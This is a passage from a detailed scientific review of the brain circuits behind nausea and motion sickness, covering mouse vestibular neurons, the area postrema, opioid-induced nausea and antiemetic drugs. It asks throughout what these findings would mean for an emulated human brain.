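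Wan and colleagues conclude that the periaqueductal connection produces the movement signs, while the solitary tract connection contributes to nausea. The claim about nausea is less secure, because activating the periaqueductal connection also made mice avoid the flavour. The researchers suggest that constant turning disturbed the mice's drinking. That is possible, but forced turning might also be unpleasant enough to teach avoidance without nausea, or the periaqueductal connection might itself contribute to malaise.

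The anatomical separation is clearer. Wan and colleagues injected a differently coloured tracer into each target region and found that only 3.2% of the labelled Cbln2 neurons contained both colours. Tracers miss some cells, so the true overlap could be larger. But if every neuron connected to both regions and the tracers worked independently, each tracer would have had to label only about 6% of the neurons to produce such a low figure. It is more likely that most connect to only one region.

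The signal probably continues from the solitary tract to the parabrachial nucleus. When Wan and colleagues inhibited excitatory neurons there while activating the solitary tract connection, the mice avoided the flavour less. But the parabrachial nucleus handles several kinds of threat, so inhibiting it might weaken an animal's ability to learn from any bad experience.

These experiments also do not show how much the solitary tract connection matters during real motion. Wan and colleagues activated it with light, but do not report removing it in mice and then spinning them. The results for eating hint that some other branch may suppress appetite. Destroying Cbln2 neurons generally improved the animals' appetite, while destroying only those that connect to the periaqueductal gray did not significantly change it. However, the second experiment had only six mice in each group, so it could have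 missed a modest improvement.

### How far the mouse results extend

Spinning a mouse at 5 g makes its balance organs signal extreme movement, whereas those of a seated person on a virtual roller coaster signal too little. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method models strong stimulation of the balance organs better than the milder mismatches that usually make people sick. The Cbln2 neurons did respond to much weaker rotation, at 0.05 and 0.5 g, and responded more as the rotation got stronger. But the mice couldn't see out of the tube, so the experiment didn't test how these neurons respond to a moving picture.

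Idoux and colleagues came closer to a visual conflict by fitting mice with striped helmets for two weeks. Whenever a mouse turned its head, the stripes moved with it, so its eyes signalled no movement while its balance organs signalled a turn. After removing the helmets, they rotated the mice to test for sickness and found that wearing the helmets had protected them. The test does not show whether the helmets made the mice feel ill at first.

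It is also unclear whether the Cbln2 or CCK neurons are the conflict neurons that Oman and Cullen described in monkeys. Both types of neuron are in the vestibular nuclei, and the Cbln2 neurons respond when something else moves the animal. But to show that they signal conflict, a researcher would also have to show that they respond less when the animal makes the same movement itself.

Wan and colleagues used only male mice, and sex may matter. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, rotation impaired movement and navigation in males but left both largely intact in females. However, *Comparing the impact of systemic pituitary adenylate-cyclase-activating polypeptide (PACAP)* reports that the tails of both male and female mice warmed during provocative motion, which researchers use as a sign of nausea. Females might therefore feel ill without showing the same movement problems. Jiang and colleagues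 note that women tend to be more susceptible to motion sickness than men, so results from male mice may not be a good guide to people in general.

### A sound that predicts the motion

If unpredicted motion causes sickness, a warning should reduce it. Wan and colleagues played some mice three seconds of noise just before each spin began and again just before it ended, the two moments when the motion changes most. Other mice heard the same amount of noise at random times during the spin.

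From day six to day ten, the mice with predictable noise circled less than those with no added noise. On day ten, they also ate more than both other groups. Random noise did not help, so the benefit can't have come from sound alone. When the researchers left out the noise on day eleven, the benefit disappeared.

The noise seems to work through the central amygdala, a forebrain region that helps animals learn which events matter. Inhibitory neurons there connect to the Cbln2 neurons in the vestibular nucleus. In mice that had learned what the noise meant, the inhibitory neurons became more active and the Cbln2 neurons responded less to the same rotation. Blocking this connection during the noise removed the benefit, and activating it without the noise reduced the circling.

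This fits the idea that prediction protects against sickness, but it does not show that the mice had corrected their internal model of motion. The amygdala may instead have reduced the vestibular nuclei's response to an event the mice expected. The relief was also incomplete, because their temperature still fell when the noise was predictable.

### The cerebellum

The cerebellum may help produce the error signal that the vestibular nuclei pass on. In the 1940s, Philip Bard and his colleagues removed two small parts of the cerebellum, the nodulus and uvula, from dogs that got sick on a swing, and the dogs became resistant to this sickness. Both parts receive signals from the balance organs and help the brain work out which way is down.

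In 1983, however, Alan Miller and Victor Wilson found that stimulating the balance system could still make cats vomit after damage to the same parts of the cerebellum. The nodulus and uvula may help the brain recognize some movements as abnormal, but a sufficiently strong or strange signal from the balance organs can evidently reach the vomiting circuits without passing through them.

### From the brainstem to the feeling

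The parabrachial nucleus sends signals to the forebrain, including the amygdala. Vestibular signals also reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Disorientation and nausea may therefore depend on partly different forebrain regions.

Jiang and colleagues' study supports this. They examined the connection from the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons near the insula, to the postrhinal cortex, which helps animals navigate. After the mice were rotated, excitatory neurons in this connection were less active than usual and inhibitory ones more active. The mice also took shorter steps, coordinated their paws less well and had trouble remembering where a platform was hidden in a pool.

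Activating the excitatory neurons improved the animals' navigation but not their walking. Inhibiting the inhibitory neurons improved both. Neither result shows that the mice felt less nauseated, and the researchers say that changing the activity of the claustrum did not affect clay-eating. A treatment that restored a person's sense of direction might also fail to relieve their nausea.

Only people can report nausea, so human brain scans can relate brain activity to reported nausea, which the mouse experiments cannot do. In *The Brain Circuitry Underlying the Temporal Evolution of Nausea in Humans* (2013), Vitaly Napadow and colleagues scanned the brains of people prone to motion sickness as they watched moving stripes. The volunteers reported changes in their nausea, so the researchers could compare brain activity before and after each increase.

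The amygdala and part of the brainstem were briefly active before nausea became strong. Longer-lasting activity followed in a wider network that included the insula, which receives information about the state of the body, and the cingulate cortex, which is involved in emotion and attention. During strong nausea, people with more activity in the front of the insula also tended to have more in the middle of the cingulate cortex.

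Nicola Toschi and colleagues (2017) looked at how the activity of these regions rose and fell together. At peak nausea, areas of the cortex that process visual motion were more closely linked with the insula and the cingulate cortex than at rest. People not prone to motion sickness showed no such change when they watched the same kind of display, which makes it less likely that the moving picture alone was responsible.

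These results fit the view that the feeling of nausea depends on the cortex as well as the brainstem. They can't establish that any one region produces the feeling, because a scan can't show whether the activity that accompanies a feeling is necessary for it. The insula and cingulate cortex are also active during pain and many other experiences, so activity there would not be enough to identify nausea in someone who couldn't report it.

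### Sickness without motion

Carey Balaban, Bill Yates and their colleagues made cats ill without moving them (Balaban, Ogburn et al., 2014, *Identification of Neural Networks That Contribute to Motion Sickness*). They implanted electrodes beside the balance organs of ten cats. On the day of the test, an investigator held each cat in a cloth-like vinyl bag. Eight cats received a weak alternating current for 90 minutes, while the other two were connected to the equipment but received no current.

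The current rose and fell once every two seconds on each side of the head, with one side half a second behind the other. No ordinary movement produces this pattern. Three of the eight cats developed strong signs of sickness, including retching, drooling and panting. Three others had milder responses, and two slept through most of the session. The two cats that received no current showed none of the signs, so being held in the bag doesn't seem to have caused them.

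The researchers then counted neurons containing Fos, a protein that appears in cells after they have been active. Cats with more severe signs had more of these neurons in several vestibular nuclei, the solitary tract and the parabrachial nucleus. The same regions appear in the mouse experiments, which suggests that the route is similar in cats, which can vomit, and mice, which can't.

Balaban and colleagues also used a statistical method to sort the active regions into five networks, which together explained more than 95% of the differences between the cats. Nine such networks would always explain all the differences among ten animals, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers suggest that the networks unrelated to visible signs may produce hidden ones such as anxiety, but they could not confirm this because cats cannot report how they feel.

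The experiment resembles one error that a simulated body could produce, in which the signal from one ear lags behind the signal from the other. An unusual pattern of activity in the nerves from the balance organs made some of the cats retch, although their bodies were still and there was no poison in their stomachs.

In the mouse experiments, researchers used light to activate vestibular neurons directly, without any unusual signal from the ears. The mice became colder, turned in circles or learned to avoid a flavour, depending on which neurons or connections were activated. The brain does not seem to need actual body movement to produce these signs.

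An error in the software that supplies an emulated brain's vestibular signals could therefore make it nauseated, even if its simulated body were lying still. This assumes that the scan is accurate, that the emulation can feel, and that human brains have a route like the one in these animals. Damage to the emulated vestibular nuclei, or a programming error that made their neurons fire too often, could have the same effect. Correcting the simulated body's signals might not help then, because the fault would be in the emulated brain.

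The emulation's chemistry would also matter. In mice, blocking the CCK-A receptor prevented the avoidance that one vestibular connection otherwise caused, so an emulation that reproduced the wiring but left out CCK might lack that part of the response. It might still experience nausea, because Wan and colleagues found that light-driven signals from the Cbln2 neurons to the solitary tract depended on glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger. An emulation could hardly work like the original brain without glutamate.

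## The area postrema and the chemical route to nausea

Chemotherapy, pregnancy and some weight loss drugs can make people nauseated even when they are lying still. Much of this nausea seems to start in the area postrema, a small brainstem region on the floor of one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. If motion sickness also depended on this region, an operator could prevent both kinds of nausea in an emulation by switching the region off.

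### How the brain samples the blood

In most of the brain, tightly sealed blood vessels keep out many of the chemicals in the blood. The vessels of the area postrema are leaky, and its neurons extend fibres into the spaces around them. *Area Postrema Cell Types that Mediate Nausea-Associated Behaviors* (Zhang, Kaye and colleagues, 2021) explains that this lets the region detect substances that can't easily enter the rest of the brain. These substances include GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and GDF15, which cells release under stress.

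The signal then travels to some of the same places as the signal from the vestibular nuclei. Excitatory neurons in the area postrema send fibres to the neighbouring nucleus of the solitary tract and to the parabrachial nucleus. Many of the fibres to the parabrachial nucleus end near neurons that act as a general alarm. *Organization of the projections of a circumventricular organ*, a tracing study in rats, reports that most area postrema neurons project to the parabrachial nucleus.

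Besides detecting toxins in the blood, the area postrema receives input from the vagus nerve, which can signal the presence of a toxin in the gut before it enters the bloodstream.

Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s showed that destroying the area postrema prevented vomiting from many drugs, so it became known as the "chemoreceptor trigger zone". According to *A History of Drug Discovery for Treatment of Nausea and Vomiting*, many researchers came to believe that substances in the blood could cause vomiting only through this region and paid less attention to other routes.

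### The cells that teach avoidance

Zhang and colleagues measured gene activity in 3,678 individual cells from mice to find out which cells the area postrema contains. About half were neurons, which fell into ten groups. Three probably came from the neighboring solitary tract, leaving seven types in the area postrema, four excitatory and three inhibitory.

Three of the excitatory types carry the receptor for GLP-1. One of these also carries GFRAL, the receptor for GDF15, and another carries a protein that transports noradrenaline. The fourth has no GLP-1 receptor but carries the calcitonin receptor, which responds to a hormone from the pancreas.

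The researchers gave chosen neurons an artificial receptor so that a drug could activate them, then tested the mice for conditioned flavour avoidance. Mice avoided a flavour they had drunk just before the researchers activated the GFRAL neurons or the noradrenaline-transporter neurons. Activating the calcitonin-receptor neurons did not cause avoidance, so whether activity in the area postrema produces malaise depends on which neurons are active.

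The researchers then killed particular neurons with diphtheria toxin. Mice without the GLP-1-receptor neurons no longer learned to avoid flavours paired with lithium chloride, with a bacterial toxin or with exendin-4 (a drug that activates the GLP-1 receptor). Killing only the GFRAL neurons also stopped mice from learning to avoid flavours paired with lithium chloride or the bacterial toxin, but not those paired with exendin-4, to which the noradrenaline-transporter neurons could still respond.

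Cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, still caused avoidance in mice without any of the GLP-1-receptor neurons, so it evidently has at least one other route to the brain. The GFRAL neurons may still contribute to the illness, since Hu and colleagues report that blocking GFRAL with an antibody relieves some of cisplatin's side effects in mice.

Substances other than poisons can also trigger nausea. Some of the same neurons carry a calcium sensor, and too much calcium in the blood causes nausea in people. Cinacalcet, a drug that activates the sensor, made normal mice avoid a flavour but had no such effect in mice without the GLP-1-receptor neurons.

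The amount of GDF15 that causes nausea may depend on how much the brain is used to. Hu and colleagues explain that most of the GDF15 in a pregnant woman's blood comes from the fetus and placenta. Women with a rare genetic variant that keeps their GDF15 low before pregnancy have about ten times the usual risk of severe pregnancy sickness. Women whose levels are always high because of an inherited blood disorder are much less likely to feel sick. If a scan preserves the brain's sensitivity to the hormone, the emulated brain might therefore become nauseated when its simulated body supplies more GDF15 than the original body did, even if that amount would be normal for someone else.

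### The cells that suppress it

The inhibitory neurons of the area postrema mostly connect to other cells nearby. Zhang, Vincelette and colleagues (2022), in *A brainstem circuit for nausea suppression*, tested whether activating these neurons could prevent nausea. In mice given GDF15 or lithium chloride, it abolished flavour avoidance. Without either substance, it caused neither a preference for the flavour nor an aversion to it, so the effect wasn't simply a reward that outweighed the sickness.

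One inhibitory type carries the receptor for GIP, another hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In slices of brain tissue, GIP reduced the electrical excitability of 8 of 13 GFRAL neurons but only 4 of 41 neurons from the other three excitatory types. A drug that blocks inhibitory signals removed this effect, which suggests that GIP acts on the GFRAL neurons through the inhibitory ones.

An injection of GIP also protected living mice from flavour avoidance caused by GDF15 or lithium chloride. After the researchers killed the GIP-receptor neurons in the area postrema, GIP no longer protected mice from GDF15. This is good evidence that the protection requires those neurons, although some GIP-receptor neurons in the solitary tract died too. Their loss matters because Figueredo Burgos, Lopez-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Opposing GIPR brainstem circuits differentially control feeding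 behaviour*, found that GIP-receptor neurons in the two regions have opposite effects on eating.

### Nausea and fullness

Drugs that activate the GLP-1 receptor help people lose weight, but they often cause nausea. Nausea does not seem to be the only reason these drugs reduce eating. In the experiments with diphtheria toxin, exendin-4 still made mice eat less after it had stopped causing flavour avoidance. Later work that Hu and colleagues review supports this, finding that GLP-1-receptor neurons elsewhere, including some in the solitary tract, can reduce appetite without causing avoidance.

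The area postrema may still contribute to fullness. In *Functional segregation of body-brain signals in the area postrema*, a preprint from Zachary Knight's laboratory, López-Cruz, Figueredo Burgos and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the fullness from GLP-1 drugs to this region. Both claims can be true if several regions suppress appetite and some can compensate when another is missing.

López-Cruz and colleagues say they made the first recordings of identified area postrema cells in behaving animals. They used an optical fibre to measure the average activity of one cell type at a time. As expected, the GFRAL neurons responded to several drugs and toxins that cause vomiting in other species. The response to lithium chloride began after about three minutes, much sooner than the body can make and release GDF15. An antibody that neutralised GDF15 didn't prevent the response, so some other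 signal must activate these neurons first. The neurons receive direct connections from the vagus nerve and from several forebrain regions, either of which could carry that signal.

When hungry mice drank a fat emulsion, their GFRAL neurons became about as active as they did after a high dose of lithium chloride, with average responses of 3.5 and 3.4 on the same standardised scale. Sugar water produced a response of only 0.1. Yet the mice showed no visible distress, and they drank as much of the emulsion in the fourth session as in the first. If it had made them feel sick, they should have learned to drink less.

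When the researchers silenced the GFRAL neurons, mice drank more fat but no more sugar. Activating the neurons with light slowed stomach emptying and made the stomach expand, as it normally does during a fatty meal.

The GFRAL neurons may not detect fat itself. When mice drank either pure corn oil or a watery emulsion of it, the emulsion produced the larger response. The mice drank nearly five times as much of the emulsion by volume but took in fewer than half as many calories from it, and volume predicted the response much better than calories did. The GIP-receptor neurons responded strongly to sugar and hardly at all to fat. López-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest that the GFRAL neurons respond to the volume of a meal unless sugar activates the GIP-receptor neurons, which inhibit them. A direct test would be to silence the GIP-receptor neurons and see whether sugar then activates the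 GFRAL neurons.

These findings suggest that the GFRAL neurons don't only signal nausea. Activating them artificially can teach a mouse to avoid a flavour, and some poisons cause this avoidance only if the neurons are working, but a similar level of activity during a fatty meal apparently causes no aversion. The recordings average over many cells, so they could miss a difference in timing or in which cells fire. Alternatively, eating may produce a second signal, perhaps in the parabrachial nucleus, that blocks the nausea but not the fullness. The preprint doesn't settle which explanation is right. For now, activity in these neurons would be poor evidence on its own that an animal, or an emulation, felt sick.

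### Does motion sickness need the area postrema?

In 1954, Wang and Chinn concluded from experiments on dogs that the area postrema was essential for motion sickness. Brizzee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from studying squirrel monkeys in 1980. The idea became standard, and *Responses of Neurons of the Canine Area Postrema to Neurotransmitters and Peptides* states that removing the area postrema abolishes vomiting from several causes, including motion sickness. Some researchers inferred that motion releases a chemical into the fluid around the brain, where the area postrema detects it.

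*A misconception of motion sickness leads to false therapeutic expectations* (1985) notes that in the original experiments, destroying the area postrema protected only some of the dogs and monkeys from motion sickness. It argues that the surgeons had accidentally destroyed other tissue nearby that motion sickness does require.

Borison and Borison (1986), in *Motion sickness reflex arc bypasses the area postrema in cats*, removed the area postrema from ten cats, then moved them up and down on a platform hung from springs. Nine still got motion sick. The one that didn't was among the five that had been susceptible before the operation, and the researchers attributed its protection to excessive damage around the area postrema. This explanation fits the argument about the earlier surgery, but it was made after the fact and rests on one cat.

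In *Role of the Area Postrema in Three Putative Measures of Motion Sickness*, Sutton, Fox and Daunton (1988) were more careful about the extent of the damage. They examined the brains of 57 rats after surgery and excluded 19 in which part of the area postrema had survived. In 23 of the other 38, the damage was confined to the area postrema and a thin layer beneath it. The rats with complete lesions no longer learned to avoid a flavour paired with lithium chloride, which confirmed that the operation had removed the chemical response. But when spun on a tilted platform, these rats learned to avoid a new flavour as strongly as rats with intact brains did.

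In *Conditioned taste aversion and motion sickness in cats and squirrel monkeys*, Fox, Corcoran and Brizzee (1990) measured avoidance and vomiting in the same animals. None of the ten cats without an area postrema vomited after an injection of xylazine, a sedative that makes normal cats vomit, and eight of them didn't learn to avoid the flavour paired with the drug. When the researchers then exposed these eight to motion, the cats as a group learned to avoid the flavour, and four vomited at least once. Results were similar in seven monkeys given lithium chloride instead of xylazine. Brizzee had led the 1980 study that seemed to show the opposite.

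| Experiment | Animals | Damage | Measure | Effect on motion sickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chinn | Dogs | Possibly extended beyond the area postrema | Vomiting | Some protected |
| Brizzee and colleagues | Squirrel monkeys | Possibly extended beyond the area postrema | Vomiting | Some protected |
| Borison and Borison | 10 cats | Excessive in one cat | Vomiting | 9 still got sick |
| Sutton and colleagues | 38 rats, some not rotated | Confined to the area postrema and the layer beneath it in 23 | Flavour avoidance | Avoidance as strong as in intact rats |
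| Fox and colleagues | 7 squirrel monkeys | Complete, with limited damage nearby | Avoidance and vomiting | Avoidance remained; 4 vomited |
| Fox and colleagues | 8 cats | Complete, with limited damage nearby in some | Avoidance and vomiting | Avoidance remained; 4 vomited |

Stray damage during the early surgeries is the most plausible explanation for the conflicting results. The solitary tract lies right beside the area postrema and receives signals from the balance system, so damage there could well interrupt the motion route. However, nobody has identified the structure that the early surgeons supposedly destroyed. A difference between species can't easily explain the conflict, because experiments on squirrel monkeys gave both results, though dogs could still differ from the other species. The choice of measure doesn't explain it either, since some animals in the later experiments vomited.

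Motion sickness therefore seems to occur without the area postrema, at least in cats, rats and squirrel monkeys. It is less clear whether the region contributes when it is intact. In the 1990 experiments, four of the seven monkeys without an area postrema vomited during rotation, compared with nine of ten intact monkeys. If the operation made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in six.

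Other results suggest that removing the area postrema can make motion sickness worse. The Borisons' cats were significantly more susceptible than normal cats, and the rats with lesions took longer to lose their avoidance of the flavour. This might be because of the lost inhibitory neurons. Zhang, Vincelette and colleagues found that inhibitory cells in the area postrema also suppress some excitatory neurons in the solitary tract, so destroying the area postrema could reduce inhibition of the motion route. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the cats and rats may have become more sensitive for some other reason.

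### What disabling it would leave

If human brains are organised in the same way, disabling the area postrema in an emulation would prevent some chemically caused nausea but not nausea from sensory conflict. López-Cruz and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the region also protects people from substances that cause vomiting. The lesion evidence on motion sickness comes from animals, so applying it to an emulated human brain assumes that humans resemble those animals in this respect and that the scan is accurate.

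Even the protection against chemicals would be incomplete. Cisplatin has another route in mice, and Sutton and colleagues note that copper sulphate in the stomach still makes animals without an area postrema vomit, apparently through the vagus nerve. The routes probably converge further on. Balaban and colleagues point out that one class of drug prevents vomiting from many causes in several species, which would be hard to explain if each cause had a completely separate pathway.

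Disabling the region could also disturb other functions. The rats in the 1988 study lost weight after surgery and had not regained it 34 days later. They also drank less than other rats when water first became available and made up for it later. López-Cruz and colleagues recorded one type of area postrema neuron that responded to falls in blood volume and blood pressure. An emulation with simulated circulation and appetite might therefore regulate them less well without its area postrema, and a badly matched inner ear could still make it sick.

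## What pain relief does to nausea

Blocking pain could leave nausea unchanged, cause it, make it worse or partly relieve it, depending largely on where the block acts. A local anaesthetic numbs the nerves in one part of the body, whereas opioid painkillers such as morphine act on the brain, spinal cord and gut. If pain relief can change nausea, the effect is most likely to appear with opioids.

### An opioid that makes movement sickening

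Lehnen, Heuser and colleagues (2015), in *Opioid-Induced Nausea Involves a Vestibular Problem Preventable by Head-Rest*, gave 36 healthy, pain-free young men a steady infusion of remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, as they lay half-reclined. While they kept still, 32 felt no nausea. An experimenter also bent each man's head, or his head and trunk together, through about 45 degrees either way once a second. This made 23 of the 36 (64%) feel sick, and some vomited. None of them had felt sick when moved like this without the drug.

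The researchers suspected that remifentanil was interfering with the balance system, so they measured the reflex that keeps the view steady during head movements by turning the eyes the opposite way. The gain of this reflex is the speed of the eyes divided by the speed of the head. In the 20 men they tested, average gain fell from 0.92 to 0.60 during the infusion and returned to 0.91 afterward. Once the infusion stopped, the loss in gain halved about every five minutes, roughly as fast as the body clears the drug.

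Lehnen and colleagues suggest that the men had a drug-induced form of motion sickness. In observer model terms, the drug changes how the body senses movement, but the brain still predicts the signals it would get without the drug. The conflict should then appear only when the head moves, which fits the results.

The men who lost the most gain did not feel the sickest, which does not fit neatly with the idea that the loss of gain caused the nausea. In the ten men for whom the researchers compared loss of gain with nausea, the correlation was −0.20 and not significant. The men who vomited also had not lost significantly more gain than the men who felt no nausea.

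Lehnen and colleagues reply that the strength of motion sickness often bears little relation to the strength of its cause. That may be true, but it makes their explanation harder to test. The study could have missed a real link for simpler reasons. It included only ten men, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.5. The reflex test also used side-to-side turns, whereas the men became sick from bending forward and backward, which mainly stimulates different canals.

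Timing provides some further support. In *A period of immobility after remifentanil administration protects from nausea*, Heuser, Schulz and colleagues (2016) gave 16 women remifentanil for half an hour, then kept their heads still for different lengths of time before moving them. In one group, the median nausea rating was 5 out of 10 when the movement came 5 minutes after the infusion and 2 when it came after 35 minutes, but this drop could have been due to chance. In the other group, the median fell from 3.5 after 5 minutes to 0.5 after an hour, which was statistically significant.

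If the women's reflexes recovered as fast as the men's, about half of the loss in gain would have remained after 5 minutes but only about 1% after 35, so the nausea that still occurred after 35 minutes would need another explanation. The bending was vigorous and may have made some of the women slightly sick by itself.

### Which signals conflict

*Preventing opioid-induced nausea and vomiting* (Heuser, Schulz and colleagues, 2017) examined whether the drugged men's balance signals conflicted with their vision or with something else. The study tested 14 men on two days, once blindfolded and once with their eyes open. Movement made eight of them sick when they were blindfolded and nine when they could see.

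| Experiment | Participants | Movement | Nausea at rest | Nausea after movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehnen and colleagues, first | 10 men | Head and trunk | 0 | 7 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, second | 10 men | Head and trunk | 1 | 7 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, third | 16 men | Head only | 3 | 9 |
| Heuser and colleagues, eyes open | 14 men | Head and trunk | Median rating 0 | 9 |
| Heuser and colleagues, blindfolded | The same 14 men | Head and trunk | Median rating 0 | 8 |

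Nausea doesn't require a conflict with vision, since the blindfolded men felt it too. Vision could still add to the nausea. The median rating was 2.5 with eyes open and 1.5 with the blindfold, and a study of 14 people can't rule out a real difference of that size.

Heuser and colleagues think the most likely conflict is between the semicircular canals and the otoliths. If the drug weakens the rotation signal by about a third, in line with the fall in gain, but does not affect the otoliths, the two signals will disagree when the experimenter bends a man 45 degrees forward. His brain will register a rotation of about 29 degrees, while the otoliths register that gravity has shifted by the full 45. According to the subjective vertical theory, this kind of conflict, about which way is down, causes all motion sickness.

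That explanation is still an inference, because nobody measured the men's otolith function. The weakened canal signal might instead conflict with signals from the neck. But bending the trunk and head together made at least as large a share of the men sick as moving the head alone, even though it probably twists the neck less. Turning drugged volunteers about an upright axis would be a better test. The otoliths would then register a steady pull, so the turning should cause little nausea if Heuser and colleagues are right.

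It is also unclear where in the balance system the drug acts. Lehnen and colleagues note that there are opioid receptors in the inner ear of rats, in the vestibular nuclei and in the cerebellum. All their volunteers developed a rhythmic, involuntary eye movement called downbeat nystagmus, which suggests the cerebellum was involved.

These experiments are good evidence that an opioid can make an otherwise harmless movement sickening. They did not test whether opioids worsen existing motion sickness, for instance in someone who already feels ill on a virtual roller coaster. The volunteers also knew they were receiving an opioid and when they were being moved, so expecting to feel sick may have raised their ratings.

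### Nausea from the drug itself

Four of the 36 men felt some nausea while they lay still, so movement can't be the whole explanation. Opioids also act directly on the area postrema, whose neurons carry the mu receptor, through which most opioid painkillers work. Zhong and colleagues describe experiments in ferrets with loperamide, an opioid that people take for diarrhoea. The drug made the animals vomit even after surgeons had cut the vagus nerve's branches to the abdomen, but not after they had destroyed the area postrema.

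Opioids also slow the stomach and intestines. The gut may then stretch and send signals to the brainstem that add to the nausea.

Paul, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Opioid Analgesia and Opioid-Induced Adverse Effects*, report that nearly 20% of people on long-term opioids have nausea and vomiting, though the exact mechanism is still unclear. Perilla Orozco, Pantoja Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Opioid-Induced Nausea and Vomiting in Patients With Cancer*, give a higher estimate for people with cancer, about 25–40% of whom feel nauseated on opioids, usually within one to three days of starting the drug or increasing the dose. Cancer and its other treatments also cause nausea, so it is hard to know how much is due to the opioids.

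Perilla Orozco and colleagues also describe a study of 416 cancer patients in which people with a history of motion sickness were more likely to feel sick on opioids. This is consistent with the balance system playing a role. But the strongest predictor was nausea from earlier chemotherapy, which suggests that some people are more prone to nausea from any cause.

In *Sick of Feeling Sick*, Harry, Okafor and colleagues (2024) describe a 60-year-old man who got good relief from chronic nerve pain with the opioid methadone and an implanted spinal cord stimulator. Six weeks after starting methadone, he developed constant nausea that lasted for months. He lost 50 pounds and became suicidal, but he refused to reduce the methadone because he feared the pain would return.

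Four antiemetics, drugs that reduce nausea or vomiting, had not helped him. In hospital, an antihistamine gave him a few hours' relief at a time. His doctors then applied a patch of scopolamine, a motion sickness drug. The nausea stopped within three hours and did not return during his stay.

Harry and colleagues conclude that the patient's balance system was strongly involved, partly because the nausea was worse when he got up and moved around. The case can't prove this, because his doctors changed several other drugs in the same few days and six weeks is a long delay for opioid-induced nausea. But it does show that a person can have good pain relief and still find nausea unbearable. In the second remifentanil experiment, which tested healthy volunteers, all seven men who felt sick after being moved rated nausea as the drug's most unpleasant effect.

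### Opioids can also suppress vomiting

In animal experiments, however, opioids sometimes reduce vomiting. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on where the drug acts. Activating μ receptors in the area postrema seems to promote vomiting, while activating them in the nucleus of the solitary tract seems to inhibit it. The result would then depend on how much of the drug reaches each region.

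Lucot (2016), in *Effects of naloxone on motion sickness in cats*, found signs that opioids restrain motion sickness in particular. Naloxone blocks opioid receptors, and large doses can make cats vomit. Much smaller doses made them more sensitive to motion, presumably because their own opioids could no longer hold the sickness back. Fentanyl, an opioid closely related to remifentanil, instead shortened the bouts of retching and vomiting.

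This may not contradict the experiments on people, in which an opioid made movement more sickening, because Lucot measured how long the cats retched, whereas the human volunteers rated how sick they felt. An opioid might disturb the balance system enough to cause nausea while also damping the vomiting reflex. Differences in species and dose could also matter. Less retching on an opioid is therefore weak evidence that an animal feels less nauseated.

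Pain relief can also reduce nausea indirectly if the pain was causing it. Many people feel sick during a migraine, and a drug that ends the migraine may end the nausea too. Pain relief should not help someone whose nausea comes from a sensory conflict, because they have no pain to relieve.

### Antiemetics and pain

Antiemetics generally don't relieve pain, which suggests that pain and nausea don't depend on the same mechanism. Doctors choose among antiemetics according to the cause of the nausea.

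| Type of drug | Examples | Main uses | Evidence on motion sickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscarinic blockers | Scopolamine | Motion sickness, nausea after surgery | Effective in people |
| Antihistamines (H1 blockers) | Dimenhydrinate, meclizine | Motion sickness | Effective in people |
| 5-HT3 blockers | Ondansetron, granisetron | Chemotherapy, radiation, surgery | Little effect in people |
| NK1 blockers | Aprepitant, netupitant | Chemotherapy, surgery | Shortened retching in cats |
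| Dopamine blockers | Metoclopramide, haloperidol | Chemotherapy, surgery, stomach infections | Not a standard treatment |

Scopolamine and antihistamines are standard treatments for motion sickness, but neither is a standard painkiller. Scopolamine blocks muscarinic receptors, which respond to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Antihistamines block histamine H1 receptors, but many also block muscarinic receptors, so it is hard to say which effect matters more in people.

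Animal experiments suggest that histamine contributes to motion sickness. Zhong and colleagues describe rats that learned weaker flavour avoidance after motion when researchers injected an antihistamine directly into the brainstem region that controls vomiting. Raising the activity of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down histamine in that region also reduced motion sickness, and lowering the gene's activity increased it. The antihistamine can't have worked by relieving pain, because nothing had hurt the rats.

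The 5-HT3 blockers show that different causes of nausea also need different drugs. They block a serotonin receptor on the vagus nerve and in the brainstem. *The anti-emetic potential of the 5-hydroxytryptamine3 receptor antagonist BRL 43694* reports that the drug, now called granisetron, protected ferrets from vomiting caused by chemotherapy drugs and X-rays. It did not help dogs given apomorphine, which activates dopamine receptors. They vomited an average of 9.3 times with granisetron and 9.5 times without it.

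Drugs of this type also do little for motion sickness. Ondansetron works well in cancer patients, but simulating it would probably not help much if an emulation's nausea came from a badly matched inner ear.

NK1 blockers work against more causes. They block the receptor for substance P, a chemical messenger involved in both vomiting and pain. In *Profile of Antiemetic Activity of Netupitant Alone or in Combination with Palonosetron*, ferrets given morphine retched or vomited 33 to 55 times in the next half hour. A dose of the NK1 blocker netupitant prevented this completely. It also prevented vomiting from apomorphine and copper sulphate, so it probably acts at a point that several routes to vomiting share.

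Because substance P carries pain signals in the spinal cord, drug companies also tested NK1 blockers as painkillers. The drugs looked promising in animals but mostly failed to relieve pain in people, although they do reduce vomiting. Opioids relieve pain without reliably reducing nausea. Scientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

Drugs stop vomiting much more easily than nausea, which weakens this argument. In dogs given morphine, a related NK1 blocker prevents vomiting but doesn't consistently reduce the signs of nausea. Zhong and colleagues report that a three-drug combination prevents vomiting in about 90% of patients on the kinds of chemotherapy most likely to make them sick, but that nausea remains a problem. A drug that only stopped vomiting wouldn't help an emulation that has no stomach.

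### People who feel little pain

Familial dysautonomia is a rare inherited disorder of the nerves that carry sensation and control the internal organs. People with it are less sensitive to pain and temperature, but many have crises of severe nausea and retching, along with high blood pressure, a racing heart and sweating. Reduced sensitivity to pain evidently does not prevent severe nausea.

The implications of this for sensory conflict are less clear, because people with familial dysautonomia can still feel some pain, especially from their internal organs, and the crises seem to come from poor control of the heart, blood vessels and gut.

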